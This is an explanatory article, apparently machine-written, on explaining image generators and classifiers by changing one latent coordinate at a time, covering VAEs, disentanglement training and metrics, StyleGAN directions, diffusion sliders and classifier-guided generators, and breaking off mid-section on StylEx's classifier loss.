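# Explaining image models by changing one latent coordinate at a time, and the limits of having people name the changes

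## What does changing one latent coordinate show?

An image generator is a program, nearly always a neural network, that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The numbers are called latent coordinates, "latent" because nobody measured them or wrote them down, and they took on their meaning during training. If you change one number and run the program again with the others fixed, the picture comes out a little different. A face may gain glasses, or a leaf may turn brown. Moving one coordinate through a series of values produces a row of such pictures, called a latent traversal. Researchers use traversals to find out what a generator has learned and, with one addition, what influences an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories.

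### Generators and encoders

A generator is a function $G$ that takes a list $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$ and returns an image $x = G(z)$. The list may have only six coordinates, even when the image is a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture made of 12,288 numbers. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that a few meaningful axes of variation can stand in for data too large to inspect directly. A person can learn what six coordinates do by changing them one at a time for a few minutes, but could not do the same with 12,288 pixel values.

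An encoder does the reverse of a generator, turning an image into a list of numbers. Together they form an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it; most papers call the generator half the decoder. With an encoder, a researcher can start from a real photograph, find its list and begin changing numbers. However, the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that nothing in a plain autoencoder's training stops the lists from collapsing into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and changing a coordinate so that the list falls in an empty region may well produce an image of nothing recognizable.

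The variational autoencoder, or VAE, deals with those gaps. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, had the encoder output a mean and a spread for every coordinate instead of a single value, and fed the generator a random draw from that range. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The first term rewards a close reconstruction of the image. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's output $q(z|x)$ departs from the prior $p(z)$, a distribution fixed in advance. The prior is usually the standard normal distribution, in which each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty pulls the lists for different images towards a shared region around zero, where they overlap. Overlap makes neighbouring lists easy to confuse, and Burgess, Higgins and colleagues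 (2018) point out in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that this confusion adds the least reconstruction error when neighbouring lists represent images that look alike. Training therefore favours small changes in the picture for small steps in a coordinate, which traversals depend on. This holds imperfectly, however. In a standard VAE trained on pictures of a single blob, Burgess and colleagues found places where a tiny step moved the blob a long way or produced two blobs.

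A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator on random lists of numbers against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data. They compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve under pressure from the other until the fakes pass for real. Without an encoder, a researcher who wants to start from a real photograph has to find a list for it. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced StylEx, a system for explaining classifiers, adds an encoder and trains it alongside the generator. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) searched for the list whose image came closest to the photograph. Both papers used StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic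 photographs.

### Making a traversal

The procedure begins with a base image. Either an encoder converts a real picture into a list $z$, or the researcher draws $z$ at random from the prior. The researcher then picks a coordinate $i$, replaces $z_i$ with a series of values from low to high, runs the generator once for each value, and lays the resulting images side by side. For the value $t$, the image is

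$$x(t) = G(z_1, \ldots, z_i = t, \ldots, z_d)$$

Burgess and colleagues inferred a list of coordinates from a seed image, then moved each coordinate in turn between −3 and 3 while holding the rest at their inferred values. As in a controlled experiment, only one input changes, so that input accounts for every difference along the resulting row of images.

The other coordinates in the formula determine the base image, so the same coordinate may do something else in a row that starts from another face. One row is therefore weak evidence of what a coordinate does in general. In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024) make two rows from different starting points and look for the pattern they share. They also extend the method to diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many steps. For these models, they move the whole list of coordinates by increasing amounts along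 a latent direction, which is a fixed combination of coordinates that change together (a single coordinate is the simplest case).

*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) helps make the procedure concrete. It contains 480,000 computer-drawn pictures, 64 by 64 pixels each, of a solid object against a floor and a wall. Six factors determine every picture: floor colour, wall colour and object colour (10 values each), the object's size (8), its shape (4), and the orientation of the scene (15). Each combination occurs exactly once, giving 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 pictures.

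In *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of VAE on these pictures, each with six latent coordinates. They drew a base list from the prior and moved one coordinate at a time from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6. This gave eleven images per coordinate and 66 per model, which fit on one page as six rows. In the example they illustrate, the row for the third coordinate shows the wall turning. Their method found no clear pattern for the first and fifth coordinates.

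The two unclear rows suggest that the six coordinates don't match the six factors one to one. If those two coordinates do nothing, the other four must encode all six factors or lose some. If they change several things at once, a viewer has trouble naming the change. Researchers call a model disentangled when each coordinate controls a single factor, and entangled when the factors mix.

Coordinates that do nothing are common because of the VAE's penalty term. The penalty on a coordinate is zero when the encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for it on every image. Burgess and colleagues note that such a coordinate can carry no information about the image. The generator therefore learns to ignore it, and every picture in its row is the same.

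Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made *dSprites*, another dataset used often in this literature, to test disentanglement. It contains 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, at 6 sizes, 40 rotations, and 32 positions along each axis. Like 3D Shapes, it is useful because the true factors behind each image are recorded, so anyone can compare a traversal with them.

MNIST consists of 70,000 scanned handwritten digits, each labelled with which digit it is, but it doesn't record anything else that varies in the handwriting. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) reports traversals on these digits for a model with ten coordinates. Four of them had no visible effect. Another turned an 8 into a 6 at one end of its range and into a 3 at the other. That coordinate is hard to name, because one viewer might see the loops of the 8 opening on different sides, while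 another might see only that the digit changes.

### Why the values run from −3 to 3

The range of −3 to 3 comes from the prior, because a standard normal variable falls within it with probability 0.997. *Feature Disentanglement of Robot Trajectories* (2021) gives the same figure to justify using this range for a model of robot movements. Outside the range, the generator receives latent values that it rarely received in training, so its pictures are a poor guide to what it learned. The step size is chosen for convenience. In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu and colleagues kept the range but used steps of 1.5 for their VAEs, which gives five pictures instead of eleven.

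The convention assumes that a trained coordinate has the same spread as the prior, which is not always true. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) describes VAEs in which every coordinate followed a bell curve but a few had a standard deviation much smaller than 1. Instead of a fixed range, the researchers used 1.5 times the lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2, the value 3 lies fifteen standard deviations out, so most of a conventional row would show images decoded from values that real pictures never take. Readers therefore need to know the range to interpret a row of images. The 8 became a 6 at −5 and a 3 at 5, both outside the usual limits.

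### What a heat map leaves out

The most common visual explanation of a classifier is a heat map, a colour overlay marking the image regions that contributed most to the output. Methods such as Grad-CAM compute it by tracing the output back through the network. A heat map is good at showing where the features a classifier uses are located. It can reveal, for instance, that a classifier of horse pictures relies on a copyright notice in the corner.

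A heatmap is much better at showing which region of an image matters than what about that region matters. *Explaining in Style* points out that properties such as size and colour have no location, so a heatmap cannot mark them, and that marking a region does not show how it would have to change for the output to change. If a heatmap highlights a cat's eyes, the classifier may depend on the size of the pupils, their shape, or the colour around them, and the heatmap would look much the same in each case. A traversal in which the pupils widen from left to right, while the rest of the cat stays the same, separates these possibilities.

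Kirchler and colleagues applied four heat-map methods to a network that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. All four highlighted mainly the mouth and partly the eyes, which is where people look too. They then edited the faces with a generator. Darker skin and hair changed an uncertain prediction for one face to a confident "not smiling", and more makeup pushed the prediction towards "smiling", with the expression almost unchanged. The mouth did matter, since adding a slight smile to another face flipped the result, but on some faces closing an open mouth barely lowered the smiling score. Someone with only the heat maps would have had no reason to look for the effects of skin, hair and makeup.

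That experiment is better evidence for edited images in general than for traversals. Kirchler and colleagues mixed image styles by hand through an interface, which alters many latent values at once, and they acknowledge that they could not always separate skin tone from lighting. They were also sceptical of automatic edits, because moving a face along a ready-made "makeup" direction changed its shape and expression too. The coordinate must change only one thing for a traversal to answer the question that a heat map leaves open.

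Heat maps also have the advantage of needing no generator. They work on the photograph itself, whereas a traversal can show only what its generator can draw. Edited images can at least show where a change occurred. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) pairs a StyleGAN generator with an encoder, shifts the latent values, and subtracts the unshifted reconstruction from the shifted image. This produces a map of the pixels that changed, alongside the shifted image, which shows how they changed.

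Traversals are therefore a form of concept-based explanation, which uses properties that a person can recognise from one image to the next. In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu and colleagues observe that most methods for explaining a whole model rank its features by importance, which helps little when nobody knows what the features mean. If changing a coordinate adds glasses to face after face, that coordinate controls glasses, whichever pixels they occupy. Until someone recognises the property, though, the explanation refers only to a numbered coordinate and not to a concept.

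### Explaining the generator, explaining a classifier

People make traversals for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to understand the generator itself. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) trained models on images of galaxies, encoded a sample image, and adjusted one latent factor at a time. It shows rows of images for the six most sensitive of ten factors. Here the images are the only evidence of what regularities the model has learned from the data.

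The other purpose is to explain a separate classifier $C$, which also requires running $C$ on every image $x(t)$ in the row to get a score $C(x(t))$. If the score hardly changes, whatever that coordinate alters has little effect on the classifier, at least for this base image. If the score changes a lot, the row shows a change that affects the classifier's output. An edited image that shows what would alter the output is called a counterfactual image. In a made-up example from *Explaining in Style*, such an image supports the statement that the classifier's probability for "cat" would have been 10% lower if the pupils had been larger.

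This result describes the classifier, not cats. According to the paper, an edit that changes the output need not change the true label, because the classifier may have absorbed a bias from its training data. Finding such biases is a large part of the method's appeal, especially in medicine. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) applies latent traversal to chest X-rays and builds on a method by Cohen and colleagues, who used a simple autoencoder to exaggerate or reduce the features behind a prediction. The classifier determined the direction of change, and the autoencoder, which had learned nothing about clinical concepts, generated the images.

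Either use produces a strip of images, sometimes with a score under each. In the 3D Shapes example, eleven images show a wall gradually turning, but nothing in the model labels that change "orientation." According to *LatentExplainer*, researchers have mostly named such changes by using labels that came with the training data or by writing descriptions themselves. If a coordinate matches no existing label, someone has to look at the strip and describe what changed.

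## When does one coordinate control one visible thing?

A row of images is easy to name when only one visible thing changes along it and the same thing changes in rows that start from other images. If a face turns, smiles and loses its glasses within one row, the annotator (the person naming the changes) can pick one change or list them all, but neither makes a good name for the coordinate. How often this happens depends on how the generator divides the variation in its training images among its coordinates. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to train a VAE to have disentangled coordinates.

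### Training for separate coordinates

Their model, β-VAE, is an ordinary VAE with one extra number, β, in front of the penalty term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta \, D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

With β set to 1, β-VAE is an ordinary VAE. A larger β penalizes the encoder more for departing from the prior, so the coordinates can carry less information about each image. Higgins and colleagues reasoned that a model with limited capacity has to find an efficient code. If the images vary in several independent ways, they expected that code to use a separate coordinate for each, because the prior also treats the coordinates as independent. They used β = 250 for photographs of celebrities and β = 5 for pictures of chairs. In the celebrity photographs, changing an ordinary VAE's coordinate for head rotation also changed expression, glasses and gender, while β-VAE separated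 head rotation from the rest.

A high β makes the reconstructions lose fine detail. Researchers can't calculate the best value in advance, so they have to choose it by eye or with a score that needs labels. One of the coordinates that Higgins and colleagues present as a discovery also changes an elderly man into a younger woman. This may be a single factor in the training images, but an annotator needs at least two words to describe it.

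Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, took the penalty apart to find out which part of it does the work. Averaged over the dataset, it is a sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\Big(q(z) \,\Big\|\, \prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{KL}(q(z_j) \,\|\, p(z_j))$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of lists across all the training images. The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much a list narrows down which image it came from. The middle term, the total correlation, is zero when the coordinates are independent. For two normally distributed coordinates with correlation $\rho$, it equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 0.51 at a correlation of 0.8. The last term keeps each coordinate close to its prior.

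β-VAE multiplies the whole sum by β, including the mutual information that the generator needs in order to rebuild the image. Chen and colleagues multiplied only the total correlation and called the result β-TCVAE. *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics* (2019) writes its objective as the ordinary VAE's minus $(\beta - 1)$ times the total correlation. On dSprites and a set of synthetic 3D faces, β-TCVAE separated the known factors better than β-VAE and lost less accuracy as a model of the images.

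GANs needed a different device, since they have no encoder and so no such penalty to adjust. In 2016, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, had already split the generator's input into a noise list $z$ and a short code $c$. An ordinary GAN generator is free to ignore the code, so they added a reward for mutual information between the code and the image:

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda \, I(c;\, G(z,c))$$

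$V$ is the usual objective over which the generator and discriminator compete, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. In practice, another network estimates $c$ from each generated image, and the generator's reward is larger when the estimate is close. For MNIST, the code had one part with ten possible values and two continuous parts between −1 and 1. After training without labels, the ten-valued part controlled which digit appeared, well enough to classify digits with a 5% error rate once the researchers had matched values to digits. The continuous parts controlled slant and width. The researchers already knew that there are ten digits when they chose a ten-valued code, and Higgins and colleagues list this reliance on prior knowledge as a weakness of InfoGAN.

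### Why the images alone cannot settle the axes

Independence is a weaker property than disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues point out that older statistical techniques easily produce independent coordinates, but that these don't generally line up with the factors behind the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem that formalizes this observation. For any distribution with a density over two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many reversible functions $f$ leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one, so that $\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$ almost everywhere.

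The two-dimensional Gaussian case needs only a rotation. Suppose a generator $G$ draws simple scenes from two independent standard normal coordinates, where $z_1$ controls how dark the wall is and $z_2$ controls how large the object is. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves distances, so $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, and it preserves areas too. The new pair therefore has the same density as the old one, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard normals. Now define a second generator that undoes the rotation before it draws:

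$$G'(u_1, u_2) = G\!\left(\frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With inputs from the standard normal distribution, $G'$ produces every image with the same probability as $G$. The total correlation of the coordinates is zero for both.

The traversals of $G$ and $G'$ look quite different. In $G'$, moving $u_1$ from −3 to 3 with $u_2$ held at 0 takes both $z_1$ and $z_2$ from about −2.1 to 2.1, so the wall darkens while the object grows. Moving $u_2$ with $u_1$ held at 0 makes the object grow while the wall gets lighter. An annotator could name the coordinates of $G$ in a few seconds, but would need to describe a combination of changes for each coordinate of $G'$. No number of unlabelled images would help a training method choose between $G$ and $G'$, because both produce the same images.

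The argument is easy for the Gaussian because it is round, so rotating it leaves it unchanged. A rotation can change a uniform distribution on a square, but Locatello and colleagues' theorem also covers that case, with a more complicated $f$.

To see what happens in practice, they also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors, using six VAE methods (including β-VAE and β-TCVAE), six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the arbitrary choices made in training, such as the network's starting values. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Settings picked on one labelled dataset and reused on another did at least as well as a random choice only 59.3% of the time, even when the same disentanglement score was used on both. A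 researcher who trains one of these models on unlabelled photographs may get nameable coordinates on one run and muddled ones on the next, with no reliable automatic way to tell them apart.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of images. Locatello and colleagues accept that real images may have structure that a method can exploit with suitable built-in assumptions, and they list weak labels and the order of video frames as promising sources of help. In the wall-and-object example, a researcher given pairs of images that share a wall but differ in object size could reject $G'$, since both of its coordinates change within each pair.

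An assumption about the generator can also do the job. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require that small changes in different factors alter the pixels in perpendicular patterns:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Under this condition and some technical ones, they prove that independent factors can be recovered, up to their order and individual scales, if at most one is Gaussian. The rotation example has two Gaussian factors, so this result doesn't rule it out. For factors that depend on each other, they assume instead that every combination of values can occur. They also cite earlier work showing that the VAE objective implicitly favours perpendicular effects, which would help explain why VAEs disentangle synthetic datasets as often as they do. *Mechanistic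 Independence* (2025) likewise makes assumptions about how the factors act rather than how they are distributed.

Simon and colleagues present their proof as a challenge to the impossibility result, but it seems closer to an example of what Locatello and colleagues had asked for, an explicit assumption about where the images come from. It is less clear whether photographs satisfy that assumption. A smile and a turn of the head both move the pixels around the mouth, and those two patterns of change need not be perpendicular. Repeated training runs can also agree with each other and still miss the true factors. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines agreement between runs and recovery of the true factors as separate properties. An annotator could therefore give the same name to a coordinate from every run even if that coordinate mixes several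 factors.

### Scoring a model against known factors

The mutual information gap, or MIG, comes from the β-TCVAE paper. For each known factor $v_k$, it takes the coordinate that carries the most information about the factor, subtracts the information carried by the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, which is the most that any coordinate could carry. The score is the average over all $K$ factors:

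$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j(k)} I(z_j; v_k)\Big)$$

where $j(k)$ is the most informative coordinate for factor $k$. The score runs from 0 to 1. In the rotated generator $G'$, both coordinates carry equal information about the wall, and equal information about the object, so both gaps are zero and so is the MIG. However, a single coordinate that held two factors by itself could leave a large gap for each of them. A high MIG is therefore not quite a promise that every row shows one change.

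DCI scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. To compute the scores, a researcher trains a predictor of each factor from the coordinates and records how much the predictor relies on each coordinate. Disentanglement is high when each coordinate matters for only one factor, and completeness is high when each factor depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. Disentanglement matters most for naming. If two coordinates control glasses, completeness is lower, but an annotator can still label each one "glasses".

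Both scores need images with known factors, which is why so much of this research uses dSprites and 3D Shapes. Ross and colleagues also objected that nobody had tested such scores on human users, so they had people rebuild images with sliders. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer follow-up to the impossibility paper, reports that the scores don't always agree with one another.

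### Finding directions in a finished GAN

Training a large image generator from scratch is expensive, so many researchers look for useful directions inside an existing one. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most. Applying it to the generator's input $z$ would be pointless because of the rotation problem: the distribution of $z$ is equally wide in every direction and, as they note, its own axes are no better than random ones. But StyleGAN first uses a learned conversion to turn $z$ into an intermediate list $w$ of 512 numbers. They converted many random inputs to $w$ and computed the principal components of the results. These components were nearly independent and non-Gaussian, so rotating them would detectably change their distribution.

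In every model examined, the first 20 or so components contained all the large changes of viewpoint and layout, and about 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance. Some components still mixed concepts. The second component for faces changed both head rotation and gender, although applying it only to the generator's first three layers gave a purer rotation. Limiting the layers did not separate other mixtures. Making a car sportier moved it onto an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth, probably because these things appeared together in the training photographs. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) found that training data had a similar effect on faces. Smiling and gender were entangled in a generator trained on one dataset but uncorrelated in one trained on another.

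Directions of large spread also need not match visible concepts. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of making a street market more festive. A person would notice this change straight away, but it need not match any principal component.

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studies the values that control individual channels in StyleGAN2. Each layer builds the picture by combining many channels, which are grids of numbers, and the generator computes a separate control value for each channel from $w$. These control values make up StyleSpace. A generator for 1024 by 1024 pixel images has 9,088 of them, of which 6,048 act on the channels that build the picture and 3,040 on the conversion to colour.

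To score StyleSpace, Wu and colleagues needed known factors for photographs of faces, which have none. They used 40 trained classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and lipstick as a substitute. They generated 500,000 faces, kept the 31 attributes that were common enough, and for each attribute used only the 2% of faces with the highest classifier scores and the 2% with the lowest. The DCI results were as follows, with 1 as the maximum:

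| Where the numbers come from | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input list $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate list $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The architecture helps explain the ranking, because one number in $w$ influences the control values of a whole layer, while one StyleSpace value acts on a single channel. However, the scores apply to clear-cut examples of 31 attributes, so a channel's score would not drop if it also changed something outside that list. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test with other images and 25 attributes, StyleSpace scored 0.63 for disentanglement.

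In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 picture-building channels consistently affected one region, such as the hair or the mouth. Four channels controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. In bedroom pictures, only 7.8% of the channels were this local. For each of 26 facial attributes, the researchers examined the 30 most promising channels by hand. They found a single-channel control for 16 attributes, but no clean channel for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". "Young" covers skin, hair and face shape together, so a generator that separates these well may have no single coordinate for youth. Because StyleSpace has thousands of fairly clean controls, StylEx, the system for explaining classifiers, searches it for the few that change a prediction.

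### What a clean row can still hide

Even when one coordinate seems to change one thing, the row shows this only for its base image. Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that adds wrinkles to adult faces but has almost no effect on a child's. Their lipstick direction had little or no effect on men. An annotator who saw the wrinkle direction applied only to a child's face would see nearly identical pictures and might conclude that the coordinate is inactive. Only rows from other base images can show whether it is.

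The range of values shown can also mislead. Some attributes in the β-TCVAE experiments appeared only when a coordinate moved in one direction from the base image, so Chen and colleagues printed one-sided rows for them. Half the pictures in a symmetrical row would have shown something else. In the InfoGAN paper, the rows for slant and width run from −2 to 2, although training used only values between −1 and 1. The digits still looked sensible, but other generators may not do as well outside their training range. Schwettmann and colleagues note that moving the same distance along two directions can produce different amounts of visible change, so a coordinate that seems to have little effect may need a wider range.

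Interactions between coordinates are harder to show. Ross and colleagues criticise traversals for moving one coordinate at a time, citing research on learning which suggests that people understand interacting parts less well when they encounter them separately. In the 3D Shapes example, six coordinates with eleven settings each allow $11^6$, or 1,771,561, combinations, and the rows show at most 66 of them. If one coordinate changed the object's colour only when another made the object a cube, that change might easily not appear in the rows.

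### Directions in diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for most image generation, but they have no short list of coordinates to change one at a time. Their starting noise has many more coordinates than a GAN's input, and they form the image over several steps, guided by a text prompt. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) attributes the difficulty of separating meanings in the latent space to these repeated steps. Researchers therefore have to construct directions before they can make a traversal.

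Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a prompt such as "picture of a monster". They generate about 5,000 images with different starting noise and pass them through CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers reflecting their content. Principal component analysis of these lists gives a set of perpendicular directions. For each direction $v_i$, they then train a small add-on to the diffusion model, called an adapter, by minimising

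$$1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change in the image's CLIP list when the adapter is active. The strength of the adapter works like a latent coordinate. With the prompt and the starting noise fixed, raising it in steps produces a traversal. The method finds 64 directions in under two hours on one graphics processor. Some of them travel well, too, since sliders trained on "person" for attributes such as age also worked on "dog".

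These directions are perpendicular in CLIP's embedding space, so treating them as distinct in meaning relies on another network's representation. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's biases carry over and that CLIP may miss culturally specific concepts. Replacing CLIP with a face-recognition network produced finer facial directions. The changes available for people to name therefore depend partly on which outside network the researcher picks.

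*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) avoids the outside network by using the diffusion model's own response to its prompt. It generates pairs of images from the same prompt and computes how the numbers representing one word, such as "elf", would have to change to push the first image towards the second. After 10,000 such comparisons, it breaks the results down into directions with either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each result using only a few of many candidate directions. Adding a multiple of one direction to the word's numbers changes the elf in the generated image.

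One test of the method used a small diffusion model trained on drawings of shapes whose variable attributes were known. For squares, which had three varying attributes, the recovered directions covered the correct space with a precision and recall of 0.956. For circles, which had six, recall was 0.968 but precision fell to 0.726, so the method had picked up some variation that didn't belong. These figures measure whether the directions together span the right space, and they would be just as high if every direction were a 45-degree mixture of two attributes. They therefore don't show whether each direction has a simple name.

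Adding an encoder can also give a diffusion model a short list of latent coordinates. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) studies these diffusion autoencoders and draws on a finding by Yang and colleagues that cross-attention, the mechanism that connects a prompt's words to image regions, encourages disentanglement without an extra penalty. Cross-attention is therefore another example of the kind of architectural help that is needed according to the impossibility result.

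Changing one concept without altering the rest of the image remains difficult, even when researchers specify the concept in advance. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) assigned each concept its own block of numbers and edited images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 by changing those blocks. The edits produced the intended concepts at a coarse level but also changed other parts of the image. *SCALEX* (2025) notes that when directions come without labels, most methods still depend on someone inspecting the images to work out what each direction means.

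## How are the coordinates that sway a classifier found?

A StyleGAN2 face generator has 6,048 coordinates that shape the picture, far too many for an annotator to examine one by one. Most have little effect on any particular classifier's output. An age classifier, for instance, may give the same score with or without an earring. Researchers therefore run the classifier on the changed images first and keep only the coordinates that change its output. They can make this selection while training the generator or by searching a finished one, and StylEx combines the two approaches.

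### Reserving coordinates for the classifier

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, trained a VAE whose coordinates belong to two groups. Those in the group α should affect the classifier, while those in the group β should cover whatever else varies in the images. Training looks for the generator $G$ that maximises

$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda \, \mathcal{D}\big(p(G(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big)$$

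Here $Y$ is the class that the classifier predicts. The term $\mathcal{D}$ measures how well the generated images match the real ones, using the ordinary VAE objective, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without $\mathcal{D}$, the generator could change the classifier's output with images unlike any in the dataset.

The first term is the information flow from α to $Y$. It measures how much the predictions depend on α when someone sets α by hand. In general this differs from the mutual information between two quantities, because a common cause can make them vary together even if neither affects the other. In this model nothing else influences α, which is drawn independently of β, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could prove that the two are equal:

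$$I(\alpha;Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[H(Y \mid \alpha)\big]$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the prediction before α is known, and the second term is the average uncertainty that remains once it is known. With two equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If fixing α always leaves a 90% chance of one class and a 10% chance of the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.325 and the information flow is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If α controls only the thickness of a pen stroke and the classifier's output doesn't depend on thickness, the flow is zero. During training on handwritten digits, the flow was estimated at each step by drawing 100 values of α, combining each with 25 draws of β, and running the classifier on all 2,500 images.

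The researcher must also decide how many coordinates go in each group. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues start with β alone and add coordinates until the images stop improving. Then they convert coordinates from β to α one at a time until the information flow levels off. For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, this gave one coordinate in α and seven in β. Moving the α coordinate turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the prediction. Moving the β coordinates changed features such as slant and thickness but not the prediction.

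They tested the split on a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, with two coordinates in α and four in β. They encoded each validation image, replaced one coordinate with a random draw from the prior, rebuilt the image and classified it again. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced an α coordinate, but hardly changed when they replaced a β coordinate. As a control, they also classified images that they had encoded and rebuilt without replacing a coordinate, so the VAE's blurring can't explain the drop. The result was expected, since training had optimised α for this kind of influence, but it shows that the optimisation also worked on images outside the training set.

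In the digit example, a single coordinate carries everything that separates a 3 from an 8, so the obvious name for it is "3 or 8", which only repeats the classifier's task. Adding coordinates to α doesn't necessarily help. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that returns a positive result only when two separate conditions hold. With a small $\lambda$, both α coordinates pointed in the same diagonal direction, so changing either one would change both properties at once. With a larger $\lambda$, the coordinates pointed in different directions.

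The objective also averages over β. If a coordinate raised the score for pale leaves and lowered it equally for dark ones, the average prediction would not change and the information flow could be zero, even though the classifier depended on that coordinate for every leaf. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe a variant, $I(\alpha;Y \mid \beta)$, that counts such interactions, but their experiments use the simpler objective.

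### Training a generator around the classifier

*Explaining in Style* argues that this VAE method works only on small images, so StylEx uses StyleGAN2 and its StyleSpace instead. But ordinary GAN training doesn't involve the classifier, so the generator may not learn to draw the details that affect the classifier's output. If it can't draw the signs of a disease, for example, no search will find a coordinate for them.

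StylEx therefore trains three networks together: an encoder $E$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator. The classifier $C$ is already finished. For a training image $x$, the encoder produces the intermediate list $w$, and the system appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to it. Learned linear conversions turn this longer list into the StyleSpace values, from which the generator draws a copy of the image:

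$$x' = G[E(x),\, C(x)]$$

Appending $C(x)$ is called conditioning. Because every StyleSpace value is now computed partly from the classifier's output, the generator has a direct way to tie some of its controls to the prediction. The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The standard adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ trains the generator against the discriminator to keep the pictures realistic. The path regularisation $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$, taken from StyleGAN2, encourages steps of equal size in $w$ to produce changes of roughly equal size in the picture.

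The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ makes the copy resemble the original in three respects:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \|x' - x\|_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \|E(x') - E(x)\|_1$$

The first term adds up the differences between pixels. LPIPS compares the two images' features inside a trained network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The last term penalizes differences between the encoder's list for the copy and its list for the original.

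The classifier loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs on the two images:
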